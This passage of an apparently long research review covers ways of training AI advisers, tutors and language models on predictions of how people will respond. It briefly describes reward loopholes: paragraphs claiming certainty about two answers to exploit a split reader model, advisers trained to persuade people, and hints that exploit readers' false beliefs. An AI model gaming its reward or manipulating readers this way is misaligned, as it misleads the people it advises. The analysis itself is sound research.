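The policy trained for learning had one success, in the first experiment, where people with a low need for cognition scored 66% on the final test after using it, compared with 56% after using the accuracy policy. But people in this group who always received recommendations and explanations scored 64%, so the difference may be due more to poor learning with the accuracy policy than to any advantage of the learning policy. In the second experiment, this group scored 62% with both policies, and overall, test scores did not differ significantly across the six conditions for people with either a low or a high need for cognition.

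One reason is that the training data contained much less information about learning than about accuracy. Each of the 3,408 decisions in the two practice blocks measured accuracy, but only the tests that followed measured learning. Those tests had one question per concept, for 852 answers in all. Each answer corresponded to four practice questions, and a single yes-or-no answer is a poor measure of what someone learned from them.

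Another possible reason is that none of the available actions teaches well. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues favour this explanation in a later version of the study, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024). They know of only one technique that has been shown to help people learn from AI advice, which is to give an explanation without a recommendation, and the evidence for it comes from one study. They argue that the policy found the best available actions, but that even these taught people little. This may be right, but the results can't distinguish it from the possibility that the policy had too little data to find the best actions.

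The explanations also taught facts about exercise, while the task required people to weigh considerations against each other, such as a person's goals and preferences. The second experiment had 15 practice questions instead of 21, to make room for a longer test, so people had fewer chances to learn.

The second experiment also suggests that the help that teaches people the most may not get them the most right answers at the time. Among people with a low need for cognition, those who saw only explanations scored 66% on the final test, compared with 58% for those who also saw recommendations. The explanation-only group also made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. Both differences were only just significant (p = 0.04). These results make sense given how the researchers wrote the explanations, because someone can learn a true fact about running from an explanation that leads them to the wrong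 answer for the cook.

### Showing a risk score only when it is likely to help

A real adviser has to estimate when its advice will help. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2023), Noti and Chen trained a policy to do this for predictions about criminal defendants. Participants read a description of a defendant and estimate the chance that the person will commit a crime or fail to appear in court if released before trial. The policy then uses the case, the participant's estimate and an algorithm's risk score to decide whether to show the score. If it does, the participant can revise the estimate.

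Noti and Chen trained the policy on 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made in an earlier experiment. They labelled each one "advise" if the algorithm's score was closer to the actual outcome than the person's prediction, which was true in 33% of cases, and "do not advise" otherwise. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, learned to predict the label. The label does not depend on how the person would respond to the advice, so the policy is not trained directly on uplift. The method assumes that people benefit from seeing a score that is more accurate than their own prediction.

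They then ran an experiment in which 1,096 new participants each judged 50 defendants. In one group, a policy that knew the outcomes showed the score whenever it was closer to the outcome than the person's estimate, and only then. No learned policy of this kind could time its advice better. The quadratic score is one minus the Brier score, so higher is better.

| When people saw the algorithm's score | Timing correct | Quadratic score | Linear score |
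|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 53% | 0.719 | 0.560 |
| Always | 42% | 0.770 | 0.578 |
| At random | 58% | 0.755 | 0.578 |
| When the learned policy chose | 74% | 0.781 | 0.622 |
| Exactly when it was closer | 100% | 0.825 | 0.653 |
| Algorithm alone | not applicable | about 0.80 | about 0.60 |

People made better predictions when the learned policy chose when to show them the algorithm's score than when they always saw it, even though the policy showed it in only 37% of cases. They accepted the advice 31% of the time when it always appeared, 68% when it appeared at random and 74% when the learned policy chose. Rarity therefore seems to explain most of the increase in acceptance. But rarer advice improved predictions only when it was also well timed, since random advice was no better than constant advice.

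People and the algorithm together beat the algorithm alone on the linear score but not on the quadratic one. The linear score is the naive rule described earlier, which rewards overstatement. In the data the cases came from, 29.8% of released defendants violated their terms, so someone who answered 0% every time would have a linear score of about 0.70, higher than any group in the experiment. Participants with the learned policy seem to have leaned towards low estimates. They raised fewer false alarms than people who always saw the algorithm's score (23% against 38%), but missed more violations (51% against 42%).

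Good timing made the advice more useful, but people still predicted poorly. If about 30% of the experiment's cases were violations, always forecasting 30% would have earned a quadratic score of about 0.79, slightly higher than people scored with the learned policy.

People may also have learned from the advice. Their initial estimates, made before any advice on that case, were at least as good as the algorithm's score 62% of the time with the learned policy, compared with 52% when they never saw advice. But lower estimates would also produce some of this difference, and Noti and Chen's participants kept their adviser throughout, so the result doesn't measure what understanding they would retain without it.

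### Experts who may reject the advice

Advice that is probably right can still be a waste of time if the expert is unlikely to take it. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, include this in an expected team loss. The expert makes an initial decision, and the adviser can then contradict it or stay silent. Let p be the chance that the expert accepts the contradiction, and k the cost of the time spent thinking it over. The expected loss from speaking is

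p × (loss if the AI's answer stands) + (1 − p) × (loss if the expert's answer stands) + k.

If the adviser stays silent, the expert's answer stands and there is no k.

On a yes-or-no question where any error costs 1, suppose the AI's answer has probability q of being right. Since the two disagree, the expert is wrong with probability q, which is therefore the expected loss from silence. Speaking has an expected loss of p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q + k. It is worth it when

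p × (2q − 1) > k.

Suppose the AI is 80% likely to be right and the penalty for a disagreement is a tenth of the penalty for an error. If the expert accepts half of such advice, the left side is 0.30 and the adviser should give it. If the expert accepts only a tenth, the left side is 0.06 and the adviser should withhold it. Raising q to 0.95 would not change that, because the left side would still be only 0.09. If disagreement carried no penalty, the adviser should speak whenever its advice is more likely right than wrong, however rarely the expert accepts it.

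Wolczynski and colleagues propose estimating p from a trial period without real consequences. The expert makes a decision and states their confidence, then sees an ordinary model's advice and confidence, and accepts or rejects the advice. A model fitted to these records estimates how likely this expert is to accept advice, given both levels of confidence. A separate model, trained on past cases, estimates the chance that each possible answer is correct.

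Unlike the policies for exercise and bail, their prototype, TeamRules, also learns what to recommend. Its advice consists of if-then rules about the features of a case. It starts with no rules, so the expert decides everything, and then repeatedly tries adding, removing or replacing a rule. It keeps changes that lower the team's loss on the training cases, and early in the search it sometimes keeps a worse set of rules to avoid getting stuck. The search can favour rules that will convince the expert, but each rule's stated confidence is the share of training cases where it was right, so the search can't inflate it to make the rule more convincing, the way Vodrahalli and colleagues' method did.

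Wolczynski and colleagues tested TeamRules on data about heart disease, loans and staff turnover, with simulated experts. In one heart disease test, the expert was 83% accurate and an ordinary model was 78% accurate. An adviser that offered the ordinary model's prediction on every case made the overall result worse, even when there was no penalty for disagreement. TeamRules improved the result when the penalty was small and avoided making it worse when the penalty was large. In several other tests, the ordinary model was more accurate than the expert but still made the overall result worse once the penalty for disagreement was included.

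In another simulation, the expert diagnosed men with 90% accuracy and women with 60% accuracy, but was 97.5% confident about everyone. TeamRules gave this expert more accurate and more confident advice than the ordinary adviser did, and it corrected more decisions with fewer interruptions.

The experts in these tests were all simulated. They accepted advice according to the two levels of confidence, which is exactly the model of human behaviour that TeamRules uses. Wolczynski and colleagues based this behaviour on earlier studies of real people and also tested TeamRules with inaccurate estimates of it. Still, the results mainly show that the method works if its model of experts is accurate.

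### One tip for everyone

The simplest policy gives everyone the same advice. In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) chose one-line tips for players of a virtual kitchen game. Players assign a chef, a sous-chef and a server to chop, cook and plate four burgers in as few time steps as possible. The workers are good at different things, so leaving one idle is sometimes better than giving them a job they do slowly.

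Bastani and colleagues recorded games by 183 people with the full kitchen staff and 172 people who had to adapt when the chef left. They also computed Q*(state, action), the total reward from taking an action and then playing perfectly. To score a tip, they went through the recorded games and replaced the player's action with the tip's action wherever the tip applied. The tip's value is the average, over all games, of the sum of

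Q*(state, tip's action) − Q*(state, player's action).

Suppose a player gave the plating to the chef, and the fastest possible finish after that was 26 steps. If the tip's action would have allowed a finish in 23, that move adds three steps to the tip's value. A move that already matches the tip adds nothing. A tip therefore scores well if it corrects common mistakes that waste many steps. The calculation assumes that people follow the tip, and that following it doesn't much change the situations they meet later.

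Bastani and colleagues tested the tips on 1,317 new players who had the full staff and 1,011 who lost their chef. They compared the chosen tip with no tip, a tip that experienced players had picked from a list, and a tip from a simpler algorithm that imitated common moves in perfect play.

With a full staff, the chosen tip was "Chef should never plate". Players who saw it finished their last round in an average of 22.5 steps, where perfect play takes 20. In that group, 35% played the last round perfectly, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups. When the chef left, the tip was "Server should cook twice". Among players who saw it, 19% eventually played perfectly, compared with less than 1% in every other group. Players with this tip did as well in their first round without the chef as players with no tip did in their fourth.

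The experienced players' tip for this version was "Server should cook once", even though the better tip was on their list. New players followed this tip more often than the algorithm's, probably because the server is a slow cook and they had just learned to keep the server away from the stove. But the algorithm's tip produced better results, so choosing tips by how readily people follow them would have led to the wrong one. Players given the simpler algorithm's tip, "Sous-chef should plate twice", did worse than players given no tip, because it concerned the end of the game, when it was too late to save much time.

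Players also improved in ways the tip didn't mention, so they weren't just following an instruction. But the tip was still on the screen in the final round, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have played without it.

### What a short menu makes possible

All these methods choose from a limited set of options. Buçinca and colleagues' policy had four kinds of help, Noti and Chen's had two choices, and the kitchen tips came from a list short enough to check one by one. TeamRules had many possible rules, but each covered many past cases. The same action therefore appears many times in the records, so developers can estimate its effect by averaging over those cases.

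The exercise study had roughly 850 decisions for each of its four kinds of help, enough to estimate the accuracy of each to within a few percentage points. But it had only about 13 decisions for each combination of state and help, and about 7 when the AI was wrong, so some of the policy's choices in particular states were probably luck. The main pattern, to show good recommendations and hide bad ones, doesn't depend on any one state because it recurs across many. An adviser that writes free text almost never gives the same advice twice, so it needs a reader model instead of averaging.

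A short menu also limits manipulation. Noti and Chen kept their risk algorithm separate from the advice policy partly for this reason. They trained the algorithm only to be accurate, so it was not rewarded for distorting scores to influence people, and the policy could only show a score or hide it. The options on the menu still have to be safe, since true but irrelevant explanations misled people in the exercise study.

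However, the policy can't create better advice. When the exercise AI was wrong, the best available action was to say nothing, and when none of the four kinds of help taught people much, choosing among them couldn't fix that. In Noti and Chen's experiment, even with perfectly timed advice, people's quadratic score was 0.825, only about 0.02 higher than that of the algorithm alone. To do much better, people would have needed better advice or a better way of using it.

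## How are language models trained on a prediction of how people will respond?

Most of what a free-text adviser writes during training has never had a human reader, so researchers score it with a reader model fitted to earlier responses. Training repeats four steps:

1. The adviser reads a case and writes one or more pieces of advice about it.
2. The reader model predicts what a person would decide or believe after reading the advice.
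3. A scoring rule compares the prediction with the correct answer, which the developers know.
4. The training algorithm changes the adviser so that high-scoring advice becomes more likely.

The adviser doesn't see the correct answer while it writes. To earn a high reward, it has to work out what is probably true and lead a reader to the same conclusion. The reward could rise because the adviser gets better at either task.

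If developers replaced the correct answer in step 3 with the AI's own recommendation, this loop would train the adviser to persuade people to agree with it. Shu and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier systems, which used predictions of users' behaviour to pick explanations that would push people towards a chosen decision.

A reader model may misjudge unfamiliar advice, so both Band and colleagues and Shu and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the adviser's writing becomes less likely under the model that training started from. The penalty limits how far the adviser can drift from that model, but it doesn't correct errors the reader model already makes.

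### Rewarding the forecast a paragraph produces

Band and colleagues built an early version of this loop in 2024 to deal with confident false statements. Suppose a language model should be only 60% confident in a diagnosis but writes the clinical note as if the diagnosis were certain. A doctor who relies on the note may choose the wrong treatment. If the note gave the 60% figure and named the alternatives, the doctor could order another test.

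Training started from trivia questions with known answers. Claude 2, a commercial language model, turned each question into a request for a paragraph on the topic, and Llama 2 7B, a small open model, wrote the paragraph. The reward is log p, where p is the probability a reader assigns to the correct answer after reading the paragraph.

Under the log score, the penalty for a confident mistake would have no limit, so training treats any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001. Overconfidence still greatly reduces the expected reward. If the evidence supports one answer with 60% probability and another with 40%, a paragraph that gives those figures has an expected reward of about −0.67, compared with about −3.7 for one that states the more likely answer as a fact.

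Llama needed some ability to express confidence before this training. For each of 10,000 requests, Band and colleagues sampled eight paragraphs from Llama and had Claude 2 merge them into one, with confidence statements based on how many of the eight contained each claim. They then trained Llama to imitate the merged paragraphs, and used another 40,000 questions for reinforcement learning.

Running Claude as the reader at every step would have been slow, so they trained two smaller models on Claude's forecasts, rather than people's, to replace it. One model lists the possible answers in a paragraph, and the other gives each answer a probability.

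Splitting the work this way opened a loophole. The second model judges every answer separately, so its probabilities need not add up to one. A paragraph that expressed certainty about two different answers could receive 100% for each, and log 1 = 0 is the highest reward possible. Band and colleagues closed the loophole with a penalty:

r = log p − λ × |1 − sum of the probabilities of all answers|.

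They set λ to 5, so a paragraph that presents two answers as certain gets a penalty of 5. Any λ above 1 is enough to discourage inflated probabilities. Scaling up honest probabilities so that they add up to Z instead of 1 raises the score by log Z but adds a penalty of λ × (Z − 1), and log Z is smaller than Z − 1 when Z is above 1.

### What forecast training changed

For comparison, Band and colleagues trained Llama on the same questions with a factuality reward, based on whether the paragraph gave the correct answer. They measured accuracy by whether the answer the reader considered most likely was correct. They measured calibration by sorting forecasts into groups of similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so 0 is perfect.

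| Test | Factuality reward: accuracy / calibration error | Forecast reward: accuracy / calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, human readers | 59.6% / 0.404 | 60.1% / 0.116 |
| Trivia, simulated readers | 63.3% / 0.367 | 64.7% / 0.108 |
| Science exam questions, simulated readers | 56.1% / 0.439 | 56.9% / 0.213 |
| Biomedical questions, simulated readers | 38.0% / 0.620 | 38.9% / 0.342 |
| Claims in biographies, simulated readers | 39.9% / 0.601 | 46.8% / 0.266 |

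The factuality-trained model presents nearly every claim as certain, so its calibration error is its error rate. Its trivia answers were wrong 40.4% of the time, and readers had no way to tell which ones to check. The forecast reward gave similar accuracy on questions and much better information about which answers were doubtful. The difference in accuracy on biographies is harder to interpret, because models that express how confident they are also tend to make vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

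Most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning, but the forecast reward added to it. After imitating the merged paragraphs, Llama already had a calibration error of 0.163 with human readers, and the reward lowered it to 0.116. In a larger test with simulated readers, the error fell from 0.166 to 0.108.

Good calibration also doesn't make up for missing knowledge. GPT-4, a much larger model with no special training for this task, had a calibration error of 0.220 on the trivia questions, twice that of the trained Llama, but it was right 78% of the time. Someone who only wanted the answer most likely to be right would have done better with GPT-4.

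Band and colleagues asked crowdworkers to interpret paragraphs, not to make decisions of their own. The crowdworkers had to take each paragraph literally and ignore what they already knew. They were shown the correct answer, then reported how much confidence the paragraph expressed in its top answer and whether that answer was correct. The study therefore measures how much knowledge the paragraphs transmit. It can't measure uplift, because it didn't test how accurate readers were without the paragraphs, and it excludes whatever they would have contributed themselves. A correct paragraph might not have helped someone who already knew the answer, and a wrong one might have misled them.

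Claude also interpreted the trained model's confidence somewhat differently from how people did. Its readings had a correlation of 0.63 with the crowdworkers' readings. On a small sample, the correlation between one crowdworker's readings and another's was 0.89. Most of the confidence statements were percentages, which leave little room for interpretation, and Band and colleagues note that people and language models may disagree more about vaguer phrases.

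### Fitting the reader model to human decisions

In October 2026, Shu and colleagues published HD-RL, a system that writes hints for spotting AI-written posts. It uses people's decisions instead of the forecasts from Claude that the earlier system used.

Shu and colleagues collected 2,260 Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release. GPT-5.4 summarized each post, then used the summary to write a new one of about the same length, with instructions to sound casual and avoid familiar signs of AI writing. The researchers used 60% of these pairs to build the reader model, 25% to train the adviser and 15% for the final trial.

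Three commercial language models wrote hints for the posts in the largest group, and the researchers kept the two most different sets for each post. Over four months, 2,452 unpaid volunteers on a research website made 21,263 decisions with these hints and saw the correct answer after each one. They were right 61.2% of the time about human-written posts and 41.2% of the time about AI-written ones. The hints often pointed to signs of human writing, such as informality, even when an AI had written the post.

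To build the reader model, the researchers ran each post together with its hints through Qwen 3.6, an open language model, and took the list of 5,120 numbers that represents the text inside it. They trained five small networks to predict from these numbers how likely people are to answer "AI", then averaged the five predictions. They left Qwen unchanged because a large model might memorise a dataset of only 21,263 decisions.

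The reader model correctly predicted 71.0% of individual decisions on posts that were not in its training data, compared with 60.8% for a version given the post without the hints. Training the adviser depends on this difference because its eight sets of hints all concern the same post. A reader model that responded only to the post would give all eight the same score.

Shu and colleagues compare the 71.0% with a limit of 72.9%, which they describe as the best possible for a model that doesn't know who is answering. The small gap between the two is weak evidence of how good the reader model is, because of how they calculated the limit. They predicted the majority answer for each post and set of hints, then graded that prediction on the same four or so decisions. With exactly four decisions each, this method would give a limit of about 69% even if people answered by coin flip, and at least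 75% if their decisions really were 71% predictable.

The reward described earlier is 1 + log q, where q is the predicted share of correct decisions. A set of hints scores 0.89 if the reader model predicts that 90% of people will be right, 0.31 at 50% and −1.30 at 10%. A floor of −5 limits the effect of extreme predictions and applies only when q falls below about 0.25%. A small penalty for each word or part of a word keeps the hints short.

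Training made three passes through 1,130 posts, with eight sets of hints per post on each pass, for a total of about 27,000 sets to score. Getting even one human decision for each set would have required more decisions than the volunteers made in four months.

### The trial with 693 people

Shu and colleagues compared HD-RL with three advisers that also started from Qwen 3.6. One learned from a verifiable reward for its own verdict, and another from the preferences of an AI judge. The third used HD-RL, but with a reader model fitted to 21,263 decisions made by Qwen instead of the volunteers.

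The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the four advisers. Participants made 7,455 decisions about 678 posts that none of the advisers had trained on. The percentages below are estimates that adjust for differences between people and between posts.

| Source of the adviser's reward | Participants | All posts | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted human decisions (HD-RL) | 230 | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
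| Predicted LLM decisions | 136 | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| The adviser's own verdict | 119 | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| An AI judge's preferences | 208 | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

The 95% confidence interval for HD-RL is 60.4% to 66.8%, above the next best adviser's interval of 50.9% to 59.2%. Most of the advantage comes from AI-written posts, where HD-RL leads by at least 12 points. On human-written posts, it leads both the verifiable-reward adviser and the one trained on LLM decisions by about 5 points, but neither difference is statistically significant.

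The adviser with the verifiable reward was right about 85.7% of posts when it gave its own verdict, but participants saw only its hints. For an AI-written post in which a student asks for help with a project, its hints included "emotional vulnerability" and informal contractions, which many readers would take as signs of a human author. The AI judge's preferences had a similar bias, with 83.6% of the hints it preferred for AI-written posts focusing on features associated with human writing.

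The result with LLM decisions is more surprising, since that adviser had the same kind of reward as HD-RL. Shu and colleagues suggest that Qwen could already recognise AI-written text, so its decisions contained little information about which hints help people. This fits how the training works. If the stand-in would label a post correctly whatever the hints, all eight sets of hints get nearly the same reward. The algorithm then divides by the spread of those rewards, which turns tiny, possibly meaningless differences into a strong training signal.

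The uneven sizes of the four groups (230, 136, 208 and 119 people) are a concern. If people had an equal chance of joining each group, each would have about 173 people, and a split this uneven would almost never happen by chance. Shu and colleagues attribute the imbalance to random assignment. Either the chances were unequal, which would be harmless, or people left some groups more often than others before their first decision, in which case those who remained might not be comparable across groups.

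The trial also had no unaided group, so it shows that HD-RL's hints are better than other hints but not how much they help compared with no hints. The volunteers in the data-collection phase were right 51.3% of the time, but they had hints too, and those hints may have hurt them on AI-written posts. If people without hints are right about half the time, HD-RL's hints would raise accuracy by around 14 points.

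### Hints that give the answer away

Hints are not supposed to state a verdict, but their wording can reveal one. Shu and colleagues listed words that suggest AI writing, such as "polished", "balanced" and "structured", and words that suggest human writing, such as "typo" and "awkward". In the data-collection phase, volunteers correctly identified 65.3% of AI-written posts when the hints focused on AI features, and 37.3% when the hints focused on human features. The researchers didn't assign these hints at random, so the posts that received AI-focused hints may have been easier to recognise. Still, the 28-point difference is about twice the largest plausible estimate of HD-RL's uplift.

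HD-RL's own hints use this vocabulary. The hints for the post about the student's project include "carefully balanced disclaimers", "emotionally calibrated appeals" and "smooth, progressively structured sentences", while those for a human-written post about unemployment include "grammatical awkwardness". Participants could have answered based on which kind of author the hints seemed to describe, without examining the post.

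Some of the hints point to evidence that readers can check. In a post by a business graduate, HD-RL picks out the phrase "and there any", a slip that a person typing quickly might make. The trial can't separate the effect of such evidence from that of suggestive wording. One way to test this would be to show people the hints without the posts. If they could still tell who wrote the posts, the hints must imply an answer.

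If the hints work partly as a disguised verdict, the natural comparison is with an open one, but no group in the trial saw the AI's verdict. Suppose unaided people are right half the time and follow the 85.7%-accurate adviser's verdict at the same rate whether it is right or wrong. They would beat HD-RL's 63.7% if they followed it more than 38% of the time. If they instead changed their answers at the average rates in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets (34% when the AI is right and 20% when it is wrong), they would reach about 63%. These are guesses about an untested condition, but a plain verdict could have done as well as the trained hints.

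Accuracy also rose slightly with practice during the trial, which is some evidence of learning. However, the statistical analysis assumes the same rise for all four advisers, so it can't show whether participants were learning to spot AI writing or learning what HD-RL's choice of words tended to mean.

### Rewarding information that a recommendation lacks

ComplLLM, the system built by Guo and colleagues, uses no human decisions about its advice in training. Its reward, as described earlier, is the gain to an ideal decision-maker. For a case with recommendation z, findings s and outcome y, this is

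U(best decision given z and s, y) − U(best decision given z alone, y),

where U is the payoff.

To calculate this, Guo and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, list the findings in every training text. They dropped the rare findings and had the model mark which of the others appeared in each text. They then used a regression to estimate how the probability of the outcome depends on the recommendation and the findings. A program can use those probabilities to work out the ideal decision with and without any set of findings.

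Suppose the recommendation labels a chatbot's reply "not toxic", and replies with that label turn out to be toxic 30% of the time, so the ideal decision is "not toxic". A finding that the reply also condones violence might raise the estimated probability of toxicity to 70%, which would change the ideal decision to "toxic". If the reply is toxic, the finding corrects the decision. A finding that raised the estimate only to 45% would earn no reward if decisions are scored on accuracy, because the decision would stay the same.

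The adviser first learns to reproduce the smallest set of findings that gives the largest gain on each training case. It is then trained by reinforcement learning, with 12 candidate lists per case. Each list's reward is its gain divided by the largest gain available, so 1 is a perfect score. A list that includes anything not in the text earns zero, which discourages invented findings. If no findings would improve the decision, an empty list earns 1 and any other list earns zero.

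If training uses accuracy as the payoff, as Guo and colleagues' evaluations did, findings can help only when the recommendation alone would lead to a wrong decision. When the recommendation is good enough, these rules reward the adviser for giving no findings. As a side effect, a reader who learned this pattern could treat any finding as a sign that the recommendation was wrong.

Guo and colleagues tested ComplLLM on artificial data in which they had hidden two medical findings from the recommendation. It recovered the findings better than the other methods did, but still made mistakes about which patients had them. On real data, they estimated how accurate an ideal decision-maker would be with the recommendation alone and with ComplLLM's findings added. Estimated accuracy rose from 81.9% to 83.9% for heart problems in radiology reports, from 84.7% to 87.8% for toxic chatbot replies, and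 from 62.7% to 69.2% for predicting which scientific papers a conference would accept.

### How people and another AI used the findings

Guo and colleagues used the toxicity data for the study with 232 online participants. Each person judged 28 conversations in a random order, seven under each form of assistance, and earned 10 cents for every correct answer on top of a fixed payment. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority vote of the people who had originally rated the conversation. Participants always saw the recommendation, which was the view of the largest demographic group among those raters.

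People were 60.9% accurate with ComplLLM's findings (95% interval 56.7% to 65.1%), compared with just under 50% when they saw only the recommendation or the recommendation and a prediction. A fourth form of assistance showed features that predict toxicity in general, chosen without regard to the recommendation. Accuracy with it was no better, at 48.0%, so a list of relevant features isn't enough to help people.

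However, ComplLLM's findings also came with an excerpt from the reply and a sentence explaining the pattern, whereas the prediction was only a label. Some of the improvement may have come from the excerpt and explanation rather than from the choice of finding. To isolate the effect of the reward, a study would have to present findings from different methods in the same form.

Because the study treated a majority vote as the truth, a participant who sincerely disagreed with most raters about what counts as toxic was wrong by definition. The findings helped people match the raters' verdict, which is useful for a moderator who has to apply a shared standard, but this doesn't show that their judgments became wiser.

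Participants also did surprisingly badly given that they could see the recommendation. Across the dataset, the recommendation matches the majority vote 84.7% of the time, so if the conversations in the study were typical, participants could have reached about that level by copying it every time. ComplLLM's findings improved their decisions by 11 points, but they still scored about 24 points below what copying would have achieved. They seem to have relied on their own idea of toxicity and largely ignored what other people or the AI had concluded.

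The benefit varied a lot between participants. In Guo and colleagues' statistical model, the effect of the findings averages 0.45 on the log-odds scale, with a standard deviation of 0.46 across people. If the effects follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, about one person in six gained nothing or did worse.

Two physicians also reviewed findings from six heart cases. They thought most of the findings made medical sense, but one noticed that ComplLLM had missed a patient's history of heart problems, and both considered one finding only half relevant. The researchers didn't measure whether the findings improved the physicians' diagnoses.

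This reward doesn't require the reader to be human, and the findings also helped another AI. Guo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, a commercial language model, to judge whether papers would be accepted. It was right 76.6% of the time with the paper and its human reviews, and 78.9% when it also had ComplLLM's findings. ComplLLM drew those findings from the same reviews, so they gave Gemini no new facts and would not have helped an ideal reader of the reviews. Guo and colleagues suggest that the findings show a reader which parts of a text have mattered in past cases, which neither a person nor a language model can learn from one case alone.

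### What each reward assumes about its reader

| | Band and colleagues | HD-RL | ComplLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader in the reward | Models that imitate Claude's forecasts | Networks fitted to volunteers' decisions | An ideal decision-maker |
| Reader's knowledge | Only the paragraph | The post, the hints and whatever volunteers brought with them | The recommendation, the findings and how they relate to the outcome |
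| What earns reward | Probability on the correct answer | Predicted share of correct decisions | Gain over the recommendation alone |
| Effect of wording | Matters if it changes the confidence a reader takes from the text | Matters if it changes the predicted decision | None, only the choice of findings counts |

The reward for a blunt but accurate verdict depends on how the reader is modeled. The reader in Band and colleagues' system would adopt the verdict and its stated confidence, because it has no other source of information. An ideal decision-maker would also make full use of such verdicts, knowing how often they are right. Real people may ignore them, as the toxicity study suggests, and only a reader model fitted to human decisions could learn this. HD-RL's reader model was fitted to volunteers' responses to hints, not verdicts, so even it has no data on how people respond to verdicts.

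A reader model fitted to people also learns their mistakes. Suppose volunteers wrongly believe that emotional language is a reliable sign of a human author. HD-RL's adviser could then earn reward by mentioning emotion whenever it thinks a person wrote the post and leaving it out otherwise. Readers would get more answers right, but their false belief would seem confirmed. An ideal decision-maker has no such beliefs to exploit, but a reward based on one can't detect when a correct finding confuses people.

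A language model worked as a substitute reader for Band and colleagues but not for Shu and colleagues, probably because the tasks differed. Finding the answer in a paragraph and noting how confidently the paragraph states it is mostly extraction, which people and language models do in similar ways. Deciding who wrote a post draws on knowledge and habits that people and models don't share. Developers who want to save money with simulated readers would first need to check that the simulation responds to advice as people do, and a simulation that is much better at the task than people is probably a poor substitute. The same problem would affect a tutor trained on simulated students.

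Both human trials in 2026 found gains of around 10 points over the comparison conditions. Ziyang Guo and Jessica Hullman worked on both systems, so the results aren't fully independent, and other researchers have had very little time to repeat the HD-RL trial. In both trials, members of the public made quick judgments on tasks where they otherwise performed close to chance, which left a lot of room for improvement. An expert who is already right 85% of the time has less room to improve, and bad advice could change more of their correct decisions. Neither trial measured how advice would affect such a person's decisions.

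## Can an adviser be rewarded for what people understand afterwards?

Participants in the HD-RL and ComplLLM trials had some form of help with every question, so their scores mix what they understood with what the help supplied. Researchers can separate the two only by testing people without the help.

### What a test of understanding needs

A test of retained understanding needs new cases, because a student can remember that 3x + 5 = 20 gives x = 5 without knowing how to solve 4x + 7 = 31. The new cases should be of the same kind, or the test will measure something the adviser never taught. A test straight after practice may also measure things people will forget within days, so a delayed test is more informative.

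Without a comparison group, gains from ordinary practice can be mistaken for the effect of good advice. Suppose students score 50% on a first test and 60% after two weeks with an AI tutor. If similar students who practised without the tutor reach 65%, the tutor's users did 5 points worse than they would have without it, even though they improved by 10. Random assignment matters too, because students who choose to use a tutor may be more motivated than those who don't.

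As with uplift, the result also depends on what the comparison group does, which might be studying alone, reading a textbook, or using the same chatbot with one feature switched off. If one group practises for longer and scores higher, the extra time may explain the difference.

### Practice scores and test scores in school mathematics

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of score in one trial, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Hamsa and Osbert Bastani also worked on the kitchen game. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The students were in grades nine to eleven, and the trial ran for four 90-minute sessions.

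Some students practised without AI, some had a plain GPT-4 chatbot, and some had a version with instructions to give hints without giving away the answer. All of them later took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results relative to the students without AI:

| | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | 48% more | 17% lower |
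| Tutor version | 127% more | No different |

These are relative changes, not percentage points. If students without AI solved 40 of 100 practice problems, those with plain GPT-4 would solve about 59 and those with the tutor version about 91. If the students without AI then scored 50 on the test, the plain GPT-4 group would score about 42 and the tutor group about 50.

A reward for assisted accuracy would rank both chatbots above practising without AI. On the later test, though, students who had used the tutor version did no better than those who had practised without AI, and students who had used plain GPT-4 did worse. The reward would correctly rank the tutor version above plain GPT-4, but nobody could tell from the very large gain in practice scores that the tutor's students would end up knowing no more than those without AI. If a developer kept training on practice scores, students' growing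 dependence on the chatbot could be mistaken for success.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that students used GPT-4 as a "crutch" during practice. Asking the students would not have revealed the problem. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that students who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning. A reward based on which adviser students prefer could therefore favour one that leaves them knowing less.

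The trial is good evidence that assisted scores and later unaided scores can move in opposite directions. But it covers one school, four sessions and a 2023 model, so the 17% is not a general estimate of AI's effect on learning.

### Later trials of AI tutors

Newer trials have found that AI tutors can improve learning, depending on what the tutor does. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) compares ways of helping students after a mistake. Adding an explanation of the student's own error to a generic explanation did not detectably improve learning, and neither kind of explanation reliably beat showing only the correct answer.

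A Socratic tutor, which stepped in after each error and guided the student to the right answer, improved learning of the practised skills. Students also found practice more interesting and less frustrating. But they spent nearly twice as long practising, so the extra time may explain some of the improvement. A school with a fixed number of lessons would need to know whether the tutor still helps when both groups practise for the same amount of time.

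*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on language-model tutors up to August 2026. It cites several controlled trials in which tutors improved learning, usually because their help had a teaching structure or adapted to the student. Another tutor it cites made students more engaged but had no significant short-term advantage over reading. In a two-year school experiment, access to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, did not automatically lead students into substantial tutoring conversations. Another experiment from 2026 used delayed tests and found that immediate success and lasting learning need not go together.

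### Rewarding a student's next answer

If developers trained a tutor on delayed tests, they would wait weeks to find out whether a message had helped. Researchers have therefore looked for rewards they can compute straight away. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, use the predicted chance that the student's next answer will be correct. Each candidate message from the tutor gets the score

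s = λ × y + (1 − λ) × r,

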